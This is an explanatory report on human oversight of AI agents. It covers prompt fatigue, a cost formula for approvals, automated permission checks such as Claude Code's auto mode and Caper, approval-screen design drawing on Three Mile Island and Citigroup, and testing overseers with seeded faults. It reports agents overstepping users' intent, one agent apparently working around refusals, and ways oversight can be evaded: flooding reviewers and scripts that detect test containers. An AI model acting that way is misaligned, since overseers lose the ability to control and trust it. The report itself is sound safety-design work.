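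Creating a rule that lets an agent act without asking is a deliberate choice, so it is little evidence of how closely someone reads the remaining prompts. But such a rule can do more damage than a lapse of attention. A developer who allows all Python commands to avoid prompts about routine tests also won't be asked about a Python script that empties a database. Asking about everything therefore makes people catch fewer problems, partly because it tires them and partly because it leads them to switch off prompts they needed.

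*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests that if a person's approvals are a formality, the deployer should treat the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous one goes ahead, c the overseer's catch rate and r the cost of the review. Letting the action run without asking costs p × L on average. Asking costs r, plus the losses from dangers the overseer misses, which average p × L × (1 − c). Asking is cheaper when:

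p × L × c > r

This applies the Hand formula to a prompt, with c added because a review prevents a loss only if the person catches the danger. The burden of the review should include the person's time, any delay to the agent, and the safe work that false alarms stop.

Suppose the gym company's engineer costs $90 an hour and, with only ten prompts a day, catches 60% of dangerous actions. Here are two invented cases:

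| | Changing live customer records | Installing a software package |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Loss if it goes wrong | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss without a review | $20 | $0.50 |
| Loss that a review prevents | $12 | $0.30 |
| Cost of the review | $3 (two minutes) | $0.25 (ten seconds) |

Both prompts pass the test, the second only narrowly. A prompt about reading a project file would fail because almost nothing can go wrong.

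A prompt can also fail the test because the overseer is unlikely to catch the danger. If the change to customer records is hidden inside a script and the engineer would catch only 5% of bad changes, the $3 review prevents $1 of losses. The review isn't worth doing, but the action is still as dangerous. The company should block the action, improve the screen or add a safeguard. If it allows every action whose prompt fails the test, it will let through some of its worst risks.

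Practitioners' reasons for granting permission mostly concern p and L. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, 82.2% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 81.3% when its access was clearly bounded. All of these limit the possible loss. Two-thirds were less willing when a request didn't fit the task. Such a mismatch is a sign that something may have gone wrong. 56.1% would never grant an agent administrator access to the machine, and 61.7% would never grant it access to sensitive data.

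Fewer of the interviewees' reasons concern their catch rate (c), although some were wary of unfamiliar commands. People are probably poor judges of their own catch rates, so the deployer has to measure those rates.

### When an extra prompt increases the loss

The test above treats each prompt in isolation. Suppose that each day the agent makes ten changes to customer records and installs 90 packages. Suppose also that the engineer's catch rate falls steadily from 60% at ten prompts a day to 30% at 100.

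| | Ask about the 10 record changes | Ask about all 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Expected loss from record changes | $80 | $140 |
| Expected loss from packages | $45 | $31.50 |
| Total expected loss | $125 | $171.50 |
| Cost of the reviews | $30 | $52.50 |

The 90 extra prompts prevent $13.50 of losses from packages but add $60 of losses from record changes. They would reduce the total loss only if the catch rate stayed above 49%, and even then the company would have to pay for the extra reviews.

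Each package prompt looked worthwhile because the test ignored its effect on the other prompts. A better version is:

p × L × c > r + (fall in catch rate × expected loss from the other actions under review)

In this example, each extra prompt lowers the catch rate by a third of a percentage point. The ten record changes carry a total expected loss of $200, so showing the first package prompt adds about 67 cents in expected losses from missed record changes and prevents 30 cents of losses. It would not be worth showing even if reading it took no time.

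Researchers still have poor measurements of how quickly the catch rate falls as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts than early in a session, but two measurements from different people don't establish a curve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 prompts, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further prompt until reaching 20%. Sending this reviewer 64% of the 125 test actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending all 125 let through 57%. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed curve.

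The same simulation shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack had a 40% chance of success against a system that asked a person about 88% of routine actions, but it always failed against one that asked about 26%.

Yan's experiment suggests that showing people fewer prompts may not help them catch more overreach. People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreach. Another group used an AI filter that approved eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including every one that went too far. This group blocked 53.9%, so removing the eight harmless prompts had no visible benefit. The whole study took about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for anyone to tire. Without testing its overseers at different workloads, a deployer can't assume that their catch rate declines steadily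 or that it recovers after a break.

### Approving steps, plans or finished work

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) reports on 48 people who used four strategies to oversee agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how involved the person stayed. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people weren't correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible.

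A deployer that adopts plan approval should expect it to prevent some problems but should not count on it to make people better at catching the rest. Interviews and other qualitative evidence from the study suggest that people intervened when a risky moment seemed to need their judgment. No strategy received the best participant ratings on every measure.

Plan approval also uses less attention, since one decision covers many steps, but the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues criticise developers for often treating a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. A plan to delete the duplicate resources would have looked fine to Grigorev, because the danger arose when the agent unpacked the archive. An agent with an approved plan should have to ask again before departing from it or when the facts behind it change.

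Requiring approval for each action avoids that problem, but refusing one action may not stop the agent from trying the same thing another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee thought the agent had found a way around the refusals. An overseer needs to be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single command.

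Reviewing finished work lets a person run tests and see how the steps fit together, but mistakes may have multiplied by then. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when to pause a long task for a check. Frequent checks take time, but late ones mean searching more steps for the first error and redoing more work. In their example, an agent completes each of five steps correctly 70% to 90% of the time. After the second step, the quickest schedule checks only the third and fifth.

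Zhou and colleagues tested such schedules with a different group of 48 people. Tasks took 13.5% less time than when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. But the model assumes that people notice an error whenever they check, and in the researchers' preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. The model also assumes that the agent can redo the work, so the method suits shopping carts and image editing better than live databases.

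*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing actions such as payments and changes to production databases afterwards is not enough if being unable to undo them leaves an unacceptable risk. It also proposes that the agent continue with any work that doesn't depend on an action awaiting approval. Each review would then delay the agent less, and the overseer would be under less pressure to answer quickly.

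### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

Whether an action can be undone is a useful first filter, because undoing a mistake limits the loss. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logging low-risk navigation and checking the result, but generally requiring a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator similarly asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

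A deployer can also make actions reversible so that the agent no longer needs to ask about them. For example, the agent can save an email as a draft or move a file to a recycle bin. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action later.

Actions have to be sorted by their effect as well as their type. Deleting a file is harmless if it has a backup, but uploading one can be irreversible even if it is removed a minute later, because a stranger may already have copied it. Giving permission by category can also be too broad. In Yan's study, three of the four categories, such as spending money, included both actions the task required and actions that went beyond it.

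### Letting an automated check decide

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and criticised commercial agents for relying on AI checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Users can't always control these checks or see how they work. One such check, Claude Code's auto mode, is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and to let the rest run. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283.

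Anthropic's engineers tested an early version of the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, where it wrongly blocked 0.4%, and on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, where it missed 17%. In most of the misses they examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to "clean up" a code change, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

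Later tests were more favourable:

- After the safety company Apollo Research found weaknesses, Anthropic strengthened the check, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.
- In another company's test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But the same models resisted nearly all such attempts without the check, so it deserves little of the credit.
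- Among real sessions flagged for a safety review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so they may have been doing different kinds of work.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the check on requests that were deliberately ambiguous about what the agent was allowed to do. According to Yan's summary, the automated systems let some overreach through, which fits Anthropic's own finding about consent.

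After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the session if nobody is there to ask. This protects against an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous, but not against a single dangerous action that the check misses, because the person never sees a prompt for it.

For that reason, a deployer may still want a person to review the most serious actions, whatever the automated check decides. The formula shows why Anthropic still advises this for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Suppose the check stops 83% of dangerous changes to customer records and the engineer catches 60% of the rest. If a dangerous change would cause a $20,000 loss, the engineer's review prevents about $2 of expected loss but costs $3. If the loss were $2 million, the review would prevent about $204 of expected loss.

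The company shouldn't drop the $3 review yet, though. The review is worthwhile unless the check catches more than 75% of dangerous changes. With only 52 test cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 70% to 91%, and the company's mistakes may differ from those tested. However, the engineer and the check may miss the same dangers, which would make the review less useful than calculated.

### Removing the need to ask

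A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. If the agent can damage only a disposable copy of the project, there is little reason to ask a person to approve its commands. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need outside access break the isolation.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs an agent's command in a sealed container before deciding whether to allow it. Caper gives an AI model a short report of the command's effects, such as files it deleted or passwords it read. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. This helps with commands such as `npm run analyze`, whose text doesn't show what they do.

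In tests with harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm under Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching harmless tasks. One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its score may not reflect what users get. Caper can't take back anything that leaves the container, so it blocks network access during the trial. The gym company could use Caper to test a script on a copy of the database, but the script might still behave differently on the live one.

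### A ceiling on prompts per person

Chemical plants and refineries have had a similar problem with alarms. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in about 11 minutes. The American standard ISA-18.2 now treats an average of about six alarms an hour for each operator as likely to be acceptable, and 12 as the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, and a plant should be in flood less than about 1% of the time.

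By that measure, the gym company's 200 prompts in an eight-hour day, or 25 an hour, are about twice the manageable maximum. An overseer answering 400 an hour has 33 times the maximum. The targets rest largely on experience in control rooms, so they can't show what catch rate to expect at six prompts an hour. An alarm may also take longer to deal with than a prompt, but watching the plant is the operator's main job, while the engineer is trying to write software.

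The definition of an alarm may be more useful to copy than the numbers. Under the standard, an alarm must require a timely response from the operator, and engineers are supposed to remove alarms that don't. A deployer could review its prompts the same way. If overseers have approved thousands of actions through one type of prompt and an independent audit finds that none was dangerous, the deployer should consider removing that type of prompt.

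The limit on approval requests should be set per overseer, not per agent, because someone who oversees eight agents has no more attention than someone who oversees one. The deployer also has to decide what happens when an agent reaches the limit. Letting further actions through without review would give an attacker a reason to flood the overseer with requests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a flood of requests should either narrow what the agent may do or bring in a second approver. Narrowing what the agent may do seems safer, since a second person facing as many requests will tire too.

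The gym company could run the 100 most trivial actions in a sandbox without asking the engineer, and send the 90 package installations through an automated check. If the check referred two installations a day to the engineer, the engineer would see 12 prompts a day, including all ten changes to customer records. That is well under the industrial limit, but the company would still need to test whether the engineer catches more problems at 12 prompts than at 200.

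## Designing approval screens that show the danger

Suppose the gym company has cut its engineer's approval prompts from 200 a day to 12. The engineer can now read each one properly, but the command `npm run reset-test-data` doesn't say which database it will reset, so the screen has to show that. Nuclear operators and share traders have had similar trouble with their displays, and official investigations of two accidents suggest what an approval screen should contain.

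### Two displays that hid the danger

On 28 March 1979, after equipment failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened as designed to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open. The valve's light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving the power that opened it. When the control system cut that power to close the valve, the light went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and about half the reactor's core melted.

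The unusually hot pipe beyond the valve was another cue for the operators. But the valve had been leaking before the accident, so they were used to high temperature readings.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need For Change* (1979), agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but did not accept that "operator error" explained the fundamental causes. The operators' training was poor and their procedures were confusing. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators elsewhere had wrongly turned off the cooling in a similar incident, but nobody sent out new instructions.

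The design rule from the valve light is to show the measured state of a thing, rather than the instruction somebody sent to it.

The second accident happened at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollar value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

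The trader then checked one field to confirm the order's value. A price feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen gave the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

A pop-up then appeared containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from a second regulator, says that 65 of the warnings concerned limits no trader could override. The trader could dismiss all the others at once without reading them, and did. One warning concerned the total value of the order, but because of the missing price data it said only that the software couldn't find the figure.

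The limits that nobody could override removed $248 billion of the order. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it, having spotted a strange figure in another program. By then Citigroup's systems had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the bank lost $48 million.

An approval screen should show the total effect of the action first, next to what the person meant to do. A Citigroup trader could easily have understood one line showing that the order was more than 7,000 times its intended size, but the bank's software had no separate record of what the trader intended. An agent's approval screen has an advantage here because the user has usually described the task in writing.

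The trader accepted the last box even though it showed the total, which suggests that a better display alone would not have been enough. The box didn't compare the total with the intended $58 million, and it appeared after the trader had checked the order and dismissed the warnings, but the FCA doesn't explain why the trader clicked. It does say that a limit on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013.

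### What agents' prompts show now

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined the public documents of 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products ask users to approve actions while the agent is working. Their prompts vary a great deal:

| What the prompt shows | Examples | What the user still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
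| A question with almost no detail | ChatGPT's actions, Manus | What the action is |
| The raw command | Claude Code's commands | What the command will do |
| The command and an explanation of its risk | Gemini CLI, when the agent asks for wider access | Whether the explanation is right |
| The exact changes to a file | Claude Code's file edits, Devin's code reviews | What happens when the changed file runs |
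| A plan | Devin | Whether the agent will follow it |
| A summary that expands to show details | GitHub Copilot's agent mode | Whether the summary leaves out something important |

Wang and colleagues found that the most informative displays accompany file edits and plans. Most prompts are about single commands, and those usually show one line of text. The survey may have missed things that products display but don't document.

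A raw command has the same fault as the valve light, because it shows what the agent wants to tell the computer and doesn't measure anything. The agent's one-line reason isn't a measurement either, so it has the same fault.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub. In 105 of them, the user's review was part of the problem. Of these, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval, 31 involved prompts that didn't show the user what the action would do, and a few involved both.

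These 31 reports can't show how often prompts mislead people. People don't report a confusing prompt that turned out to be harmless, and someone describing a lost folder may not mention what the prompt looked like. A new screen would also have a limited effect, because the users in the 80 reports of automatic approval weren't looking at one. Zhong and colleagues argue that uninformative prompts contribute to automatic approval, because people who get many of them are more likely to turn prompts off.

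One of their examples shows how a person could read every character of a command and still not realise how much their approval permits. A user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word and searched the file for the result. One option was to approve the script and never be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the user can change.

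Short commands such as `python3 setup.py` can be just as opaque, like `npm run analyze` in the browser game.

### Running the command before asking

An effect preview deals with this by running the command in a disposable copy of the agent's workspace, recording what it does and summarising the result. Caper does this inside its sealed container in five steps:

1. It saves the current state of the container.
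2. It runs the command with the network disconnected, while a tracing tool records every request the program makes to open, change or delete a file, or to contact another computer.
3. It discards routine activity. It keeps lasting changes to files, attempted connections, text the user would see, and any reading of files that hold passwords or keys.
4. It links each attempted transfer or piece of text to the program responsible and the files that program had already read.
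5. It sends a short report to an approver, then keeps the result or restores the saved state.

The summary is essential because nobody could read the raw record. In one set of tests by Wu and colleagues, who built Caper, the typical record was 62.5 kilobytes, while the typical summary was 0.9 kilobytes, or a few short paragraphs.

In one test, the agent ran a script called `check-deps.py`, whose name suggests that it checks which packages a project needs. Caper's report showed that the script had read a file of passwords and then tried to contact an outside address, though it had changed no files. In another test, the user asked the agent to run `make migrate` to update a database, and the command also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 kilobytes to 20, which a person could find suspicious without reading any code.

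Caper's approver is an AI model, so its results show that the report contains enough information for a model to decide, but not that a busy engineer would use it well. Some of the comparisons are still useful for designing approval screens for people.

The researchers paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that had the same request and the same command. Without a report, the approver wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, compared with 1% when it had one. Having the model predict the effects from the command and the files it mentioned prevented at least as much harm as the real report, but the approver again blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. An approval screen that relies on a model's guess about what a command will do may therefore produce many false alarms.

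When the researchers removed the part of the report that showed how file contents had changed, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. A notice that a file "changed" is less useful than one showing that a comment has replaced all its code.

The results for a less capable model were mixed. With the report, it wrongly blocked 4.9% of harmless tasks instead of 53.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. This increase amounts to eight tasks out of 102 and could be chance. But a report may also reassure an approver who doesn't fully understand it, and the same could be true of a person.

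Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user has reviewed them. In one illustration, the user learns that a script added a stranger's key to the list of people allowed to log in, deleted a security log and replaced a file that runs whenever a terminal opens. The user can then discard all the changes, and the agent can't make them permanent by itself.

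Secrets need different treatment because once an agent has read a password, nobody can undo that. YoloFS therefore shows an approval prompt before the agent opens a sensitive file, and the prompt names the file instead of the command. This is a good model for approval prompts in general, because many different commands can read a login key, but the overseer has to recognise only one file name.

A preview has to cover more than the project's folder. Among the cases where an agent did harm or someone demonstrated an attack, 42% affected something outside the project, such as system files or the user's documents.

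Previews can also be wrong. A script may detect that it is in a test container and do nothing suspicious. An attacker could put misleading text in a file name or message that then appears in the report. Caper also can't test deleting a database on another server while the network is disconnected. If the gym company had no recent copy to test on, it could have the software count the matching records before deleting them.

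The delay is small, at least for the commands in Caper's tests. The container added about half a second to each command the approver allowed, and the model typically took about three seconds to decide. A person would take longer to read the report than Caper takes to produce it.

### What people miss in a longer record

More information doesn't necessarily help people find errors. Microsoft's researchers tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants looked for mistakes in the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browsed the web to complete tasks and answer questions. Finding mistakes is easier to set up in an experiment than refusing a dangerous command, but it isn't quite the same skill.

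In the first study, people used the ordinary interface, with a log of every step, summaries and screenshots. They asked the agent to put a pizza in an online basket, collect tuna recipes, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with the wrong result, including ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium question. The most common fault was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six people affected noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

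One participant made the same mistake as the operators at Three Mile Island. The participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in the basket, although the browser showed two.

The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. Another, the citation summary, explained the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. The third, the specification, listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests to the aquarium.

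| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A diagram can show a sensible series of steps without showing that the agent carried one of them out badly. Deployers that ask overseers to approve a plan should expect the same problem.

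The final interface combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the highlighted evidence. Twelve new people each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the old one. Half the agent's answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. They treated 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

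| | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge a wrong answer, when the person recognised it | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Accuracy on all tasks | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence, out of 7, when the person missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

With so few people, the data are compatible with no real gain in speed. The accuracy result is worse for safety than it looks, because the paper's averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The whole improvement came from participants wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers, down from two with the old interface.

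Participants could use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves. That may have hidden some of the benefit, because people in a hurry wouldn't redo the task.

The green ticks may have caused the increase in misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly believed that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a tick. One participant complained that the tick made the agent look "100% confident". A tick looks like the result of an inspection, but these ticks showed only the agent's opinion of its own work. An approval screen should make it obvious which statements come from the agent and which come from a measurement.

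### Why people stop reading warnings

Even a clear prompt becomes less effective when people see it every day. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning and kept falling after that. Activity fell much less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

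Brain scans don't measure whether people make better decisions. Anthony Vance and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with a three-week experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about what each app could access. People heeded the standard warnings less and less. When the warnings changed their appearance, the decline was much slower, and most people were still paying attention at the end. In a related experiment, attention partly recovered from one workday to the next, which is another reason to keep the number of prompts low.

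Making people do something before they can continue also helps. In 2008, Serge Egelman and colleagues sent 60 people fake emails that led to fraudulent websites. When the browser blocked the page until the person made a choice, 79% heeded the warning, but only one person heeded a warning that let people carry on. The interrupting alert that Li and colleagues tested also helped.

In 2013, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues taught people to ignore a box on the screen by repeatedly showing it with nothing useful in it, then put essential information there. People who had to interact with the relevant text before the continue button would work were two to three times as likely as others to make an informed decision.

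These experiments were about browsers and software installation, where refusing usually does little harm, but an overseer who refuses more of everything isn't much use. A 2007 study by José Brustoloni and Ricardo Villamarín-Salomón is more reassuring. They tested email warnings that kept changing the answers they required and delayed the person's response. People took fewer unjustified risks, with no significant change in how often they accepted justified ones.

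Wang and colleagues point to a redesign of web browsers' warnings about insecure connections as a precedent for fixing approval prompts. In 2015, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at Google reported that nearly 30% more people stayed safe after seeing Chrome's redesigned warning, although the warning was not well understood. They credited the improvement to a design that steered people towards the safe choice. Steering suits approval prompts less well than warnings about suspicious websites, because most of the actions that approval prompts describe are harmless and the overseer has to pick out the harmful ones.

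Changes in the appearance of an agent's prompt are most useful when they reflect changes in the danger. For example, the first line might normally read "test copy, 40 records" but today read "LIVE database, 31,406 records". Random colours might also hold people's attention, but they wouldn't indicate the danger. Forced steps, such as copying a number from the screen, are best kept for rare and serious actions, because an engineer who had to do this 200 times a day would probably learn to do it without thinking.

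### One deletion request, before and after

Suppose the gym company's engineer tells the agent, "Delete the bookings left over from last week's demo." The agent finds a script that deletes old bookings and asks to run it. The company's current prompt looks like this:

> **Allow this command?**
>
> `python3 scripts/purge_bookings.py --older-than 7d`
>
> Removes leftover demo bookings.
>
> Allow | Always allow | Refuse

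Everything on this screen came from the agent, apart from the question and the buttons. The script actually deletes old bookings at every gym. Here is a prompt that follows the rules from Three Mile Island and Citigroup:

| | What the engineer sees | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Bookings table, LIVE database | Database server |
| **Scale** | Deletes 31,406 bookings at 212 gyms | Trial run on today's copy |
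| **Mismatch** | 31,368 of these bookings are not from the demo gym | AI checker, using the trial run |
| **Your request** | "Delete the bookings left over from last week's demo." | You, 13:52 |
| **Reversibility** | Recoverable until 14:10 tomorrow, then permanent | Backup service |
| **Agent's reason** | "Removes leftover demo bookings." | Agent, not checked |
| **Command** | `python3 scripts/purge_bookings.py --older-than 7d` | Agent |

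The screen includes the right-hand column so that the engineer can see that the first two lines are measurements and the agent's reason is only a claim. The mismatch line is less certain than the measurements, because software has to infer from the request which gym was in the demo. The company uses a separate AI model for this, labels the model's answer and shows the engineer's own words underneath, so the engineer can check the interpretation.

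If the software can't measure something, the approval screen should show "could not measure" on that line, and the software should delay the deletion. A default value can look like a real one, as it did to Citigroup's trader.

The screen should also lose its "Always allow" button, because the script may delete different records next time. Some participants in Microsoft's first study wanted a choice other than accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal, so the engineer can also send it back with a comment, such as "demo gym only". To approve the deletion, the engineer has to type the number of bookings, a step the company requires only for large deletions from the live database.

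The evidence for these features varies in quality:

| Feature | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Target and scale, measured by a trial run | Measured effects greatly improved decisions by Caper's AI approver, which says little about people |
| Mismatch with the request | In Microsoft's studies, people did best with a list of requirements and assumptions in one comparison, but caught no more errors with the final interface |
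| Reversibility | None of the experiments described above isolated it |
| Who wrote each statement | The same is true, though Microsoft's green ticks show why it could matter |
| Typing the number before approving | People made better decisions about installing software when they had to interact with the important text |
| A first line that changes with the danger | People heeded changing phone warnings for longer, but those changes were only in appearance |

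Features that test well separately may not work well together. The new prompt has seven lines instead of three, so the first two show that the agent is about to delete 31,406 live bookings, in case the engineer reads no further. If the agent were instead about to delete 40 bookings, two of which belonged to a real gym, the engineer would have to read the third line to notice, and the many precise measurements on the screen might make a hurried approval feel safer than it was.

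## Testing whether overseers meet the standard

The gym company's written standard requires its engineer to stop 80% of attempts to delete a live table, and the new prompt should make that easier. The company doesn't yet know whether the engineer can meet the standard. It could file a certificate showing that the engineer has had an hour's training on the agent. Or it could test the engineer with seeded faults, which are harmless imitations of dangerous actions, and count how many the engineer approves.

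### What a certificate leaves out

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer and colleagues give examples of items for an oversight checklist, such as whether the overseer knows about automation bias and has had adequate training. An overseer could satisfy both items without ever having spotted a dangerous action. The checklist could also cover the overseer's skills or shift length, but Langer and colleagues point out that such a list has no clear stopping point.

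Certification can reveal little about how well people do a job, as airport screening in the US shows. A new screener for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gets at least 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours on the job, must pass certification tests, and has a proficiency review every year. The TSA also tests screeners by sending people through checkpoints with hidden weapons and imitation bombs. In *Aviation Security*, testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, Grover (2016) reports that when a contractor hired by the TSA ran these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when the TSA's local staff ran them. The screeners in both sets of tests were certified, so their certification couldn't show which results were accurate.

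Langer and colleagues describe experiments that would record whether overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. They suggest running one where the checklist leaves doubt. A checklist will always leave doubt about whether someone notices danger, so its best use is to rule out hopeless arrangements, such as an overseer whose stop button doesn't work, without the effort of an experiment.

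Langer and colleagues also warn that some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. Deployers can largely avoid this problem by basing seeded faults on dangers that competent reviewers already agree on.

### Imitation threats in real luggage

Airports have tested screeners during ordinary work for more than 20 years. Their method, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was an added image. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without that image; otherwise, staff search the bag. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

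The best evidence on whether this works as a test is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million imitation threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. In the airport's covert tests, people tried to smuggle prohibited items past the checkpoint, and screeners found the item in 79% of the tests.

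Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at spotting imitations had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item in a covert test. But the imitations were easier than the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of imitations probably won't catch 90% of real threats. An earlier study cited by Buser and colleagues found a modest link between the two kinds of test in one data set and none in another. Testing with imitations seems good enough to identify stronger and weaker screeners, but not to predict how many real bombs they would miss.

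It is less clear whether projecting threats makes screeners better at their job. We would expect it to, because screeners see threats more often and learn when they have missed one. The airport's screeners did catch more imitations over the years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. Every screener worked with projection switched on, so the study had no comparison group.

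### Testers who try to win

Covert tests can produce much worse results. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security got past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cited a source who said that checkpoints had failed more than half of a later round of tests, and that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". These results are too old to describe American airports today.

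Roth (2016), the department's inspector general, attributed the weaknesses its audits found to both human error and failures of technology. The test teams were also trying to get past the screening, so the 67 failures don't mean that 67 screeners were careless. At the European airport, the odds of finding the item in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest, after allowing for other differences. A catch rate therefore means little unless the tester also describes how difficult the faults were.

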